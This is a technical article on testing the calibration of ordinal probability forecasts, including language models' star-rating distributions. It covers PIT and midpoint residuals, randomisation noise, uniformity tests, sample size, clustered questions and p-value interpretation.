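A reliability diagram plots the actual frequency against the stated probability, so a calibrated forecast lies on the diagonal. Five categories have four cut points, so they need four diagrams. For the three-distribution example, the two diagrams would contain these points.

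| Cut point | Stated distributions | Stated probability | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | Middle and high | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Between 1 and 2 | Low | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Between 2 and 3 | High | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Between 2 and 3 | Low and middle | 0.75 | 0.79 |

All four points lie off the diagonal, although the pooled residuals are uniform. Unlike the pooled histogram, the diagrams also show at which cut points the errors occur.

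They can also miss miscalibration, because questions with the same stated probability at one cut point may differ elsewhere. This explains how the earlier example from Resin and colleagues can be calibrated at every cut point but have non-uniform residuals. The model states the "middle" and "high" distributions equally often, and both give the lowest category a 25% chance. That category occurs 10% of the time for one and 40% for the other, so the average is 25%, as stated. Errors cancel in the same way at the second cut point, so all the points lie on the diagonal.

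If a model's probabilities have many decimal places, hardly any questions share exactly the same F(t), so the evaluator has to combine neighbouring values. Gneiting and Resin let the data determine the groups through the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which assumes that the actual frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. Suppose a model gives six reviews probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 of having three stars or fewer. The outcomes, scored 1 for three stars or fewer and 0 otherwise, are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The algorithm merges neighbours wherever the sequence falls and replaces them with their average, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

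With so few reviews, the curve is mostly noise, so Gneiting and Resin add a consistency band that shows where the curve would usually lie if the forecast were calibrated. They build the band by simulating new outcomes from the stated probabilities many times and recomputing the curve each time.

### Estimating how the residuals vary with the question

Groups have sharp boundaries, but errors may change gradually with the content of a question. Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, estimate the distribution of the PIT separately for every possible input x. They prove that a forecast is right at x exactly when its PIT values are uniform there. Since there is usually at most one outcome for any x, they borrow information from similar inputs through regression:

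1. Choose a level α, such as 0.3, and record for each case whether its PIT value is below α.
2. Fit a regression that predicts this yes-or-no result from the inputs. The prediction at x, written r(α, x), should be close to α.
3. Repeat for a range of levels, and average the squared gaps between r(α, x) and α.

To judge whether the average is too large, they replace all the PIT values with random uniform numbers, refit the regressions and repeat this many times. They recommend testing the whole set of inputs first and looking at individual locations only if that test fails, with a correction for the number of locations. A plot of r(α, x) against α shows what kind of error occurs at x. For example, a curve above the diagonal means that outcomes there tend to be lower than forecast.

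Later work uses the same estimates to correct the forecasts. *Towards Instance-Wise Calibration* (2022) replaces each stated cumulative probability F(y) with r(F(y), x). Fitting such a flexible curve takes many answers. For small samples, *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee, 2026) restricts the curve to a family with a few parameters and lets only those parameters vary with the inputs. The paper applies this method to 24-hour forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity.

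Cucuzzella and colleagues assume a continuous outcome, so on an ordinal scale the randomised residual Z must replace F(Y). The correction still works at the cut points because, except with probability zero, Z is at most F(y) exactly when the outcome is at most y. In the "low" group, 2/3 of the residuals lie below 0.50 and all lie below 0.75, so replacing the stated cumulative probabilities of 0.50 and 0.75 with 2/3 and 1 gives the true distribution. But a category with a stated probability of zero still has probability zero after the correction, which is a serious limitation for distributions built from a few sampled answers.

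Texts are harder to use because the regression needs numerical inputs. An embedding represents each text as numbers, but typically hundreds or thousands of them, and an evaluator may have only a few hundred answers. A flexible regression on that many inputs mostly fits noise. The comparison with random uniform numbers still limits false alarms, but the test may have little chance of finding real errors. Zhao and colleagues found that the test's power depends on how well the regression predicts, so they choose the regression method with the smallest error on separate validation data.

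A few summary features, such as topic, length or language, are more practical. The evaluator can also use the stated distribution itself, which for five categories is four cumulative probabilities, F(1) to F(4). A regression of the residuals on these alone tests auto-calibration without fixed groups. If the regression also includes features of the text, a failed test may instead mean that the model did not use some relevant information in the question.

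## The noise from randomisation and ways to avoid it

The random draw U makes the residual uniform without a covariate, but it makes every result depend partly on chance. Software generates random numbers from a starting value called the seed. Two analysts who use the same questions, stated distributions and outcomes but different seeds will get different residuals and may reach different conclusions.

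Suppose 100 questions all have stated probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 for five ordered categories. The outcome is in category 1 or 2 for 38 questions, category 3 for 40, and category 4 or 5 for 22. A simple test counts the residuals at or below 0.5 and, at the 5% level, rejects calibration if the count is at most 39 or at least 61. The count always includes the 38 low outcomes and none of the 22 high ones. It includes each of the 40 middle outcomes only if that outcome's uniform draw U is at most 0.5, so the total is 38 plus the number of heads in 40 fair coin tosses. About 21% of seeds give a total of 61 or more, so two analysts using different seeds would reach different conclusions about a third of the time.

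Kheifets and Velasco, in *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models*, raise the same objection to tests based on randomised residuals, and add that the extra noise affects the tests' power to detect errors.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate when all questions share one stated distribution. Under correct probabilities, whether a residual falls at or below z has variance z(1 − z). If z lies in the stretch for category k, the random draw contributes

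[F(k) − z] × [z − F(k−)] / f(k)

of this. In the example, that is 0.10 out of 0.25 at z = 0.5, or 40% of the variance. With ten equally likely categories, the draw contributes only about 10% at z = 0.45, the middle of a stretch. But if a model gives the top category 90%, the draw contributes 89% at z = 0.5. The noise is therefore worst for confident models, even on a long scale.

When the probabilities are wrong, more data makes the test result less dependent on the seed. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions as above, practically every seed would lead to rejection. However, the draw's share of the variance does not shrink as the sample grows, so a borderline p-value can depend on the seed even in a large sample.

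### Averaging over several draws

The simplest remedy is to repeat the randomisation. *Semiparametric count data regression for self-reported mental health* (2021) recommends examining several sets of residuals to check that the conclusions do not depend on one set of draws.

An evaluator can also combine the draws into one curve. With M draws per question, giving residuals Z₁ to Z_M, each question contributes the share of its residuals at or below z:

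I_M(z) = (1/M) Σ 1(Z_m ≤ z), summed over m = 1, …, M.

The average of these shares over all questions should be close to z. Kheifets and Velasco compare this approach to the "average-jittering" that Machado and Santos Silva proposed in 2005, and prove that the variance with M draws is a weighted average of the variance with a single draw (weight 1/M) and the variance with no randomisation noise (weight 1 − 1/M). In the example, the variance per question at z = 0.5 falls from 0.25 with one draw to 0.16 with ten and 0.152 with 50. It can't fall below 0.15, which is the variance that comes from the outcomes.

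Drawing more residuals for each question does not add data. If someone pooled 50 draws for each of 100 questions and treated them as 5,000 independent residuals, they would calculate a standard error of 0.7 percentage points at z = 0.5. The true standard error is 3.9 points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would usually fail the test.

### The non-randomised PIT

As M grows, the share of a question's residuals at or below z approaches the probability that a single draw would fall there. An evaluator can calculate this probability directly:

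- I(z) = 0 if z is at or below F(Y−).
- I(z) = [z − F(Y−)] / f(Y) if z is between F(Y−) and F(Y).
- I(z) = 1 if z is at or above F(Y).

This is the non-randomised PIT, which in effect spreads each answer evenly over its stretch instead of placing it at a random point. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009) proposed it for checking forecasts of counts in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*. Kheifets and Velasco note that a version for unconditional distributions appears in a 1999 book by Handcock and Morris.

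The height of each histogram bar is the increase in the average of I(z) across the bar, divided by the bar's width, where the average is taken over all questions. With ten bars, an answer in category 4 of the running example, which covers 0.70 to 0.90, adds half a count to each of two bars. An answer in category 3, which covers 0.30 to 0.70, adds a quarter of a count to each of four bars. If the stated probability of the outcome is zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the whole count goes at F(Y).

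Paul and Meyer wrote a function for this histogram in the R package surveillance. It expects a cumulative distribution function that returns 0 at −1, so star ratings should be coded from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5.

The non-randomised histogram is exactly the average of the randomised histograms over all possible seeds, so it removes the randomisation noise but misses the same calibration errors. In the earlier example with "low", "middle" and "high" distributions, whose errors cancel, it is also flat in the long run.

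### How much power the random draw costs

For any error in the stated probabilities, the randomised and non-randomised curves deviate from the diagonal by the same amount on average, but the non-randomised curve varies less, which makes the error easier to detect. In the example with 38, 40 and 22 outcomes, the non-randomised curve places 38 + 40/2 = 58 of the 100 answers at or below 0.5. If the probabilities are correct, the standard error of this count is 3.9 answers, compared with 5 under randomisation, so the p-value is about 0.04. Every analyst would get this result, whereas only about a fifth would have rejected calibration using randomised residuals.

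The gain from removing the random draw depends on z. At z = 0.5 in this example, 60 answers without the draw are as informative as 100 with it. At a cut point such as 0.70, the draw has no effect, so removing it gains nothing.

The test's limits should account for the non-randomised curve's smaller variance. With the usual 5% limits for uniform residuals, a calibrated model would fail at z = 0.5 only about 1% of the time, so the test would be valid but would lose much of the gain from the smaller variance. The right limits depend on the stated distributions and can be found by simulation.

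Kheifets and Velasco measured the gain in simulations based on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. They sorted monthly changes from 1990 to 2006 into four ordered categories and predicted the category from inflation and one of four measures of economic activity. They then simulated decisions that also depended on the previous month's decision, and tested a "static" model that ignored this dependence. Both the model that generated the decisions and the static model were probit models, which assume normally distributed errors. One test compared the pooled values with a uniform distribution. Another examined pairs of consecutive months, where the static model's error should be easier to see. The table shows how often each test rejected the static model at the 5% level in simulated series of 100 months, as a range over the four measures of economic activity.

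| Method | Pooled months | Pairs of consecutive months |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 3.0–5.0% | 22.5–34.2% |
| 25 draws | 7.4–11.7% | 82.7–91.1% |
| 50 draws | 7.8–12.0% | 84.1–92.3% |
| No randomisation | 9.2–13.2% | 88.1–92.8% |

With a single draw, the pooled test rejected the wrong model no more often than it would reject a correct one. Adding draws helped, mostly over the first 25. Doubling the series to 200 months did not make up for the noise. The paired test with one draw still rejected only 23% to 42% of the time, compared with 96% or more without randomisation.

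The contrast was similar on the actual interest-rate data. The paired test without randomisation gave a p-value of 0.001 for all four static probit models, while the version with one random draw gave p-values between 0.17 and 0.50.

These figures probably overstate how much someone evaluating a language model would gain. The large improvement was in the paired test, which checks for dependence over time, and a set of unrelated questions has no time order. The pooled test is more like a residual histogram, but its power rose only to about 10%, partly because the error was in the dependence between months, which pooling mostly hides.

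### The midpoint residual

If one averages the M residuals themselves for each question, instead of counting how many fall below z, the result approaches the middle of the stretch:

[F(Y−) + F(Y)] / 2.

This midpoint residual is a single number that does not depend on a random seed. In the running example, its five possible values are 0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. Li and Shepherd's probability-scale residual (2012) is the same quantity rescaled to run from −1 to 1. It equals the stated probability of falling below the outcome minus the stated probability of falling above it. For category 4, this is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, which equals 2 × 0.80 − 1, where 0.80 is the midpoint residual. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Model diagnostics of discrete data regression*, prove that this relation between the two residuals holds in general.

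Under auto-calibration, the midpoint residual averages 1/2, because it is the average of Z over the random draw and Z itself averages 1/2. But its variance is too small. In the example it is

2 × 0.10 × 0.45² + 2 × 0.20 × 0.30² = 0.0765,

compared with 1/12, or 0.0833, for a uniform variable. The difference is the variation within the stretches. A stretch of length f(k) contributes f(k)³/12, so for a single stated distribution the variance of the midpoint is

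[1 − Σ f(k)³] / 12, summed over the categories.

The shortfall is much larger for confident models. With stated probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.90, 0.03 and 0.02, the variance is only 0.023. Comparing this with 0.083 would suggest that the stated distribution was far too wide, even if it was exactly right. Reference bands for uniform residuals therefore do not apply to midpoints, and the same mistake explains the false rejections that Feng and colleagues found. For a pool of questions, the correct reference variance is the formula's average value over the stated distributions.

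With that reference, midpoints can reveal errors in spread as well as location. If all five categories in the running example occur equally often, the average midpoint is still 0.5, but the variance rises from 0.0765 to 0.117. Midpoints are also convenient for plotting average residuals by group or against a covariate, since their average should be 0.5 in every group chosen by the stated distribution. Lin and Liu caution that this is guaranteed only for the average. Individual points can show patterns even when the model is correct.

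### Surrogate residuals and the latent variable

Liu and Zhang (2018) proposed another residual for ordinal regression, the surrogate residual. It relies on a latent variable, an unobserved continuous quantity that is supposed to determine the category. For reviews, this might be the reviewer's exact degree of satisfaction. In the usual model, the latent variable is

L = μ + ε,

where μ depends on the features of the case and ε is a random error with a known distribution. The answer is category j if L falls between the cut points α(j − 1) and α(j), which are the same for every case. In a probit model, the error is standard normal, as *A new goodness-of-fit measure for probit models* describes.

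To compute the residual, the analyst draws a random value S from the distribution of L, restricted to the interval for the observed category, and subtracts the expected value of S given the features. If the running example came from a probit model with μ = 0, the cut points would be −1.28, −0.52, 0.52 and 1.28, so an outcome in category 4 would give a value of S between 0.52 and 1.28.

This closely resembles the randomised PIT residual. Lin and Liu prove that, given the data, the surrogate residual has the same distribution as Z converted to the scale of the latent error. For a probit model, it is therefore Dunn and Smyth's normal-scale residual. It also has randomisation noise. According to the documentation for *surrogate*, a function in the R package PAsso for ordinal data, the result will differ with every call.

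A language model's stated distribution does not define a latent variable. Its cumulative probabilities give percentiles, but no information about the distribution of the error or the positions of the cut points. For instance, Z = 0.77 becomes 0.74 if the error is normal and 1.21 if it follows the logistic distribution that many ordinal regressions use.

There may be no single latent scale that fits all the questions. The normal cut points relative to μ for the star-rating distributions A and B from the earlier pool of 200 reviews are as follows.

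| | 1 or 2 stars | 2 or 3 stars | 3 or 4 stars | 4 or 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution A | −1.64 | −1.28 | −0.67 | 0.52 |
| Distribution B | −0.25 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 1.64 |

If the two distributions differed only in μ, the gaps between neighbouring cut points would be the same in both rows. Instead, the first gap is 0.36 for A and 0.78 for B, and the last is 1.20 for A and 0.61 for B. Letting the spread of the error differ between A and B would not explain these gaps either, because they are not proportional. An evaluator could still convert Z to a normal scale for plotting, but this would not show that a common latent variable exists.

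### Functional residuals

Lin and Liu drop the latent variable and keep the whole range of possible residuals. Their functional residual for a question is the cumulative distribution function of a random point in the stretch for the outcome, which is the same as I(z) in the non-randomised PIT. For category 4 in the running example, it is 0 up to 0.70, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.90. The average of these functions over the questions should follow the diagonal, and Lin and Liu call the plot of this average a function-to-function plot.

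Their main addition is a way to plot the functions against a covariate. Each case is drawn as a vertical strip over its stretch, shaded by the density 1/f(Y), and overlapping strips form a heat map. If the model is right, the shading should be even from top to bottom at every value of the covariate, apart from chance variation. In a simulation with 1,000 answers in five ordered categories, a correct model gave an even heat map, whereas two conventional residuals were distributed asymmetrically. The average function also followed the diagonal among cases with a negative covariate.

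They applied the method to expert ratings of 4,898 wines. A heat map against free sulphur dioxide led them to add a squared term for it to the model.

*A Unified Framework for Residual Diagnostics in Generalized Linear Models and Beyond* (Liu, Lin and Zhang, 2025) presents functional residuals for a broad class of regression models. The R package unifres implements them, according to its *Methodology*.

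Although these papers are about regression, the functional residual needs only the stated probabilities and the outcome, so it also works for a language model. The horizontal axis could show the length of a review or, if the evaluator has recorded no features, the mean of the stated distribution. The functional residual does not give a single number for each question. An evaluator who needs one must use the midpoint, a random draw or, where its conditions hold, the double PIT residual.

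### Reporting randomised results

An evaluator who uses randomised residuals should choose the seed and the number of draws before seeing any results, and report both along with the software version so that others can reproduce the calculation. Results from a single seed may still be unrepresentative, so the evaluator should show several draws, preferably next to the non-randomised histogram.

Analysts should not pick one draw after seeing the results, because they could usually get the verdict they wanted. In the example where 21% of seeds lead to rejection, trying ten seeds gives a 91% chance of at least one rejection, and a single seed is usually enough to get a pass.

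If each draw produces its own p-value, the evaluator needs to combine them with a method that allows for dependence, because all the draws share the same outcomes. Fisher's method, a common choice, assumes the p-values are independent. It combines ten p-values of 0.20 into about 0.04 because it treats them as weak evidence from ten separate experiments.

Doubling the median p-value gives a valid p-value however the draws depend on each other. If the evaluator rejects calibration when the doubled median is at most 5%, each rejection requires at least half of the p-values to be at or below 2.5%. When the model is calibrated, the expected share of such p-values is at most 2.5%, so the share can reach one half at most 5% of the time. Multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of draws, as in the Bonferroni correction, is also valid.

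Both methods are cautious. In the example with 100 answers, the median p-value over all seeds is 0.13, so the doubled median is 0.27, whereas the non-randomised test gave 0.04 for the same data. Repeated draws show how much the result depends on the seed, but for a formal test it is usually better to use a statistic without random draws and simulate its reference distribution.

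## Testing uniformity with a limited number of answers

With few answers, even a perfectly calibrated model has an uneven histogram of residuals. If 100 residuals go into ten bars, each bar has an expected height of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so heights of 6 and 14 are unremarkable. A test reduces the unevenness to a single number, the test statistic, and compares it with the values that correct probabilities would produce. Test statistics differ in which errors they detect.

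Two errors show the differences. Suppose a model gives every question the stated probabilities in the first row of this table.

| Category | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| True probabilities, location error | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| True probabilities, spread error | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

With the location error, outcomes tend to be higher than the model predicts. With the spread error, they fall in the outer categories too often.

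### What the main tests detect

The binned chi-square test divides the interval from 0 to 1 into bins and applies Pearson's statistic, X², to the number of residuals in each bin instead of to category counts. The statistic ignores the order of the bins, so the test has some power against every pattern of error but is not especially good at detecting any of them. For both errors in the table, the chi-square distance between the true probabilities g and the stated probabilities f, Σ (g − f)²/f, is 0.075, so the test treats them as equally large.

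The result of a histogram check can depend on the choice of bins. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2021) plots one sample of 250 values twice, and the histogram stays within its 95% limits with 20 bars but not with 50. Those limits apply to each bar separately, so even if the values were uniform, two or three of 50 bars would fall outside them on average.

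Other tests avoid bins by using the empirical distribution function, F̂(z), which is the share of residuals at or below z and should be close to z everywhere. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest absolute gap between F̂(z) and z, and its 5% limit is about 1.36/√n for n residuals. At the four cut points, the location error produces gaps of −0.05, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.05, because the shortage of low outcomes accumulates. The spread error produces gaps of 0.05, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.05. The 5% limit falls to the size of the largest gap at about 185 answers for the location error and about 740 for the spread error.

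The Cramér-von Mises statistic adds up squared gaps over the whole interval, so a moderate gap over a long stretch counts for more than a brief large one. If Z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest residual, the statistic is

W² = Σ [Z₍ᵢ₎ − (2i − 1)/(2n)]² + 1/(12n), summed over i = 1, …, n.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic is also more sensitive to location errors, with an average squared gap of 0.0065 for the location error and 0.0015 for the spread error. Watson's statistic subtracts from it n times the squared distance between the average residual and 0.5. This removes most of the effect of a location error and makes Watson's statistic better at detecting spread errors.

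The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is also weak near 0 and 1, because its limit is the same at every z even though F̂(z) varies much less near the ends than in the middle. With 400 answers the limit is 0.068, which is 2.7 standard errors at z = 0.5 and 4.5 at z = 0.1.

Simultaneous bands correct this by allowing less deviation where chance produces less. If the residuals are uniform, the number of them at or below z follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability z. Säilynoja and colleagues simulate many sets of n uniform numbers and record the smallest binomial tail probability along each simulated curve. They then set the band so that 95% of the simulated curves stay entirely inside it. They plot F̂(z) − z to make departures easier to see. The location error then gives a curve that stays below zero, and the spread error gives a curve that rises at both ends and falls in the middle.

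On samples of 100 values, the bands did about as well as several specialised tests, except that the bands rejected uniformity somewhat less often when the values bunched around 0.5. Values bunch this way when a model's stated distributions are too wide.

Checks of the mean and variance are simpler and often more powerful. The average residual should be 0.5, with a standard error of 0.289/√n. The location error moves it to 0.575, and the spread error leaves it at 0.5. The average squared distance from 0.5 should be 0.083. The spread error raises it to 0.102, and the location error doesn't change it. Each check therefore detects one of the two errors well and is nearly useless for the other.

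Feng and colleagues instead convert the residuals to the normal scale and apply the Shapiro-Wilk test of normality. In their simulations, which used 20 to 1,000 observations, the test rejected correct models close to 5% of the time. But the test only checks whether the values follow a normal distribution, whatever its mean and variance. If a language model's ratings were so optimistic that the converted residuals were normal with a mean of −0.5, the model would still pass 95% of the time. This is less of a problem in regression, where fitting the model usually keeps the residuals centred. Feng and colleagues also report that the test had little power for yes-or-no outcomes.

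### The simulation test

Published limits for these statistics assume independent uniform residuals, so they don't apply to midpoints or to the non-randomised curve. A simulation provides the right limits for any statistic:

1. Choose a statistic and compute it from the actual outcomes.
2. For every question, draw an artificial outcome from the stated distribution.
3. Recompute the statistic from the artificial outcomes, without changing the stated distributions. If the statistic uses random draws U, make new ones.
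4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. Count the simulated values that are at least as large as the actual one, add 1, and divide by the number of simulations plus 1.

If 299 of 9,999 simulated values are at least as large as the actual one, the p-value is (299 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.03.

If the stated probabilities are right and the outcomes are independent given those probabilities, the real outcomes arise in the same way as the artificial ones. The actual statistic is then one of 10,000 values produced by the same process, so it lands among the largest 5% at most 5% of the time. This is true whatever the formula for the statistic and however few the answers, so the test is also valid for the variance of the midpoints, the largest gap in the non-randomised curve or the ranked probability score.

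The argument requires complete stated distributions. When a language model gives all five probabilities, the evaluator has nothing to estimate and can draw artificial outcomes directly from them. In regression, the analyst would have to refit the model to every artificial data set to get even an approximately valid test.

The simulation treats every stated distribution as correct, so strictly speaking it tests auto-calibration, whichever statistic is used. A model with exactly uniform residuals but wrong stated distributions may fail a simulation test of the non-randomised curve slightly more than 5% of the time. Rejecting such a model is correct, because its probabilities are wrong.

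The treatment of ties affects the procedure's error rate. The version in *Classifier Calibration* (2021) counts only simulated values strictly greater than the actual one and does not add 1. Gneiting and Resin add the 1 but also leave out ties. Leaving out ties makes no difference for a continuous statistic, but it matters for counts. Suppose the statistic is the number of top-category outcomes among ten questions, each with a stated probability of 0.10, and the actual number is three. Counting ties gives a p-value of about 0.07, and leaving them out gives about 0.013.

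One must also decide whether to resample the questions. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) describes consistency resampling, which draws a new set of predictions with replacement from the original set and then draws outcomes from those predictions. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) tried this with the expected calibration error on 10,000 simulated data sets, each with 250 predictions over ten classes, and the test rejected a calibrated model too often. The five steps above avoid this problem because the actual and artificial data sets differ only in their outcomes.

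Simulation also provides a scale for measures that have none. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) points out that the estimated error of a calibrated model is usually not zero, so the estimate alone cannot show whether a model is calibrated. In a small worked example in *Classifier Calibration*, a class-by-class version of the expected calibration error is 0.179. That value is hard to judge by itself, but only about 1.6% of 1,000 simulated values were larger.

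### How many answers a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a given error. Suppose the evaluator wants 80% power at the 5% level to detect the spread error from the start of this section.

Since every question has the same stated distribution, one can apply the chi-square test directly to the five category counts. The counts add up to n, so X² has four degrees of freedom. For a calibrated model, X² averages 4, and its 5% limit is 9.49. The error adds about n × 0.075 to this average. With 160 answers it adds 12, and X² exceeds the limit about 80% of the time.

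Now suppose the evaluator sorts randomised residuals into ten bins of equal width. The bin edges include all four cut points, so the error still adds n × 0.075. But X² now has nine degrees of freedom, with an average of 9 under calibration and a limit of 16.92. The five extra degrees of freedom measure only how the random draws U spread the residuals within the stretches for categories 2, 3 and 4. They add no information about the model and make the error harder to distinguish from chance. With 160 answers the power is about 66%, and it takes about 209 answers to reach 80%.

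Using fewer bins does not necessarily help. Five equal-width bins have four degrees of freedom, as the counts do, but their edges at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 do not match the cut points. The bins therefore mix neighbouring categories, which reduces the distance from 0.075 to 0.044, and the test needs about 273 answers.

| Test | Answers needed, location error | Answers needed, spread error |
|---|---|---|
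| Chi-square on the five counts | 160 | 160 |
| Chi-square on ten bins of randomised residuals | 209 | 209 |
| Mean of the randomised residuals | 115 | Almost no power |
| Mean of the midpoints | 105 | Almost no power |
| Average squared distance of the randomised residuals from 0.5 | No power | 125 |
| Average squared distance of the midpoints from 0.5 | No power | 110 |

An evaluator who expects a particular error can test for it with about a third fewer answers, but may miss other errors. A sensible compromise is to test the mean and the squared distance at the 2.5% level each and use the band plot for description.

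Detecting smaller errors requires many more answers. If every probability in the example were off by half as much, the distance would be a quarter as large, and the test on the counts would need about 640 answers.

When the stated distributions differ between questions, the total counts no longer contain all the information, and no simple formula gives the power. The evaluator can estimate it by simulation before collecting any outcomes. In each repetition, the evaluator alters every question's stated distribution by the smallest error worth finding, draws an outcome from each altered distribution, and runs the planned test on the simulated outcomes. The share of repetitions in which the test rejects is the estimate of its power.

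### Questions that share an event, author or document

All these calculations assume that outcomes are independent, but in sets of questions they often aren't. Ten questions may depend on the result of one election, or ten reviews may come from one harsh reviewer. Even if each stated distribution is right on its own, the outcomes within a group can be correlated, which makes the residuals high for some groups and low for others.

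For groups of m questions in which any two residuals have correlation ρ, the variance of an average is larger than under independence by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The average over 500 answers from 50 documents is then only as precise as the average over 500/1.9, or about 263, independent answers. The relevant correlation is that of the quantity being averaged, such as whether a residual is at or below 0.5.

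Ignoring the groups makes false alarms common. A test of the mean with a nominal 5% error rate would reject a calibrated model about 15% of the time. For the chi-square test on five counts, the rate would be about 29% if the factor of 1.9 applied equally to all the counts.

Adding questions about the same documents helps less than adding documents. Doubling the questions per document from 10 to 20 raises the effective number of answers from 263 to 345, while doubling the number of documents instead raises it to 526.

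Resampling whole documents gives a standard error that allows for dependence. The evaluator draws 50 documents with replacement from the original 50, keeps all ten answers for each, and recomputes the quantity of interest. The standard deviation of the results over a few thousand repetitions estimates the standard error. This estimate is unreliable with only five or ten documents, however many questions each has.

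The simulation test needs a different change, because drawing each artificial outcome separately makes its limits too narrow. The evaluator can generate ten correlated uniform numbers for each document and assign to each question the category whose stretch contains its number. Each artificial outcome still follows its stated distribution, but outcomes within a document are now correlated. The model's probabilities do not determine how strong this correlation should be, so the evaluator has to estimate or assume it, and the test is no longer exact.

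Selecting one question at random from each document restores independence without assumptions about the correlation, but leaves only 50 answers. Säilynoja and colleagues recommend similar thinning for sequences of correlated simulation draws.

Dependence between residuals can also make a test reject too rarely. In *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, Tesso and Vehtari (2026) study residuals from leave-one-out cross-validation. The models fitted for different cases share nearly all their data, which makes the residuals more evenly spread than independent ones. In one simulation with 500 observations and a very flexible model, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected a correct model 0.2% of the time instead of 5%. This problem does not affect probabilities that a language model states without seeing the outcomes, but it can arise if someone corrects those probabilities by cross-validation on the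 test questions.

Tesso and Vehtari propose computing a p-value for each residual and combining the p-values with a formula whose extreme values depend little on the correlations. One of their tests kept its error rate between 4.7% and 5.2% in every setting they tried. But their tests had practically no power when the true distribution had lighter tails than the model's, so they would be a poor choice for a language model suspected of spreading its probabilities too widely.

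### What a p-value leaves open

A test may fail to reject calibration only because it had too few answers. With 50 answers, the chi-square test on five counts detects the spread error about 29% of the time, which is its power against that error. Lee and colleagues stress that passing a test does not show that a model is perfectly calibrated. They suggest collecting more data or testing other forms of calibration, and say one may use the model as if it were calibrated until contrary evidence appears. Using the model this way seems reasonable only if the test had a good chance of finding errors large enough to matter, so an evaluator should report the test's power alongside its result.

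A small p-value does not show that the error is large. If 100 outcomes split 15, 20, 30, 20 and 15 where the model predicts 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10, the chi-square p-value is 0.11. If 400 outcomes split in the same proportions, the observed mismatch is the same, but the p-value falls to about 0.000005 because there is more data.

With enough answers, a test will reject almost any model. If the true probabilities were 0.105, 0.20, 0.39, 0.20 and 0.105, no stated probability would be off by more than one percentage point. Errors that small would rarely matter in practice, but a test on about 16,000 answers would have an 80% chance of rejecting the model. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example using predictions of low birth weight. A standard chi-square test clearly rejected calibration, yet a "calibration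 band" for the true frequencies included the diagonal, which marks perfect calibration, at every predicted probability.

Reporting the size of the error with an interval is more informative. The size should be a quantity that readers can interpret, such as the share of residuals below 0.1 or above 0.9, which should be 20% for a calibrated model, whatever distributions it gives. In the example with 400 answers, the share is 30%, with a 95% interval from 25.5% to 34.5%. The model therefore underestimates how often extreme outcomes occur by between 5.5 and 14.5 percentage points. If the answers came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the interval would widen to between 3.8 and 16.2 points.

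Distances such as the chi-square distance need a correction first, because chance makes them positive even for a calibrated model. For the 400 answers, X²/n is 0.075. A calibrated model would average 4/400, or 0.01, and subtracting this leaves 0.065. Lee and colleagues similarly correct their measure of calibration error so that it averages zero for a calibrated model.

An interval can also support the conclusion that a model is calibrated well enough. The evaluator sets a tolerance in advance, for example that the share of residuals in the two outer tenths should be within 5 percentage points of 20%. The model then passes on this measure only if the whole interval lies between 15% and 25%. Under this rule, a small sample makes the model less likely to pass, not more. If the true share is exactly 20%, about 670 independent answers give an 80% chance of passing.

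Dimitriadis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to yes-or-no predictions. Their band contains the entire curve of true frequencies with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, assuming only that higher predictions go with higher frequencies. If the whole band stays within the tolerance, an evaluator can conclude that the errors are small at every predicted probability. On an ordinal scale, the evaluator could draw one band for each cut point, and with four cut points each band would have 98.75% confidence. The bands require far more data than a single summary, since Dimitriadis and colleagues need at least 5,000 observations for a usefully narrow band.

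## Applying the check to a language model's answers

Language models often put far too much probability on a single category. Wang and colleagues measured this in *CORDIAL* (September 2026) for four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used Amazon reviews and CMU-MOSEI, a collection of transcribed video segments with sentiment labels on a seven-level scale. They read the token probabilities of the answer options, and the largest averaged between 0.92 and 0.96. But the top answer of their main model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, was right for only 66% to 75% of the reviews and 32% of the transcripts.

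Log loss is the average of −ln f(Y), where f(Y) is the stated probability of the outcome that occurred, so lower is better. The table compares the main model's log loss with that of a forecast that gives every category the same probability. It also shows the loss after two corrections. Temperature scaling flattens or sharpens all distributions with one parameter, while CORDIAL can also shift them up or down the scale.

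| Data set | Equal probabilities | Uncorrected model | Temperature scaling, 20 labels | CORDIAL, 20 labels | CORDIAL, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music reviews | 1.609 | 1.339 | 0.693 | 0.473 | 0.420 |
| Beauty reviews | 1.609 | 2.052 | 0.766 | 0.596 | 0.541 |
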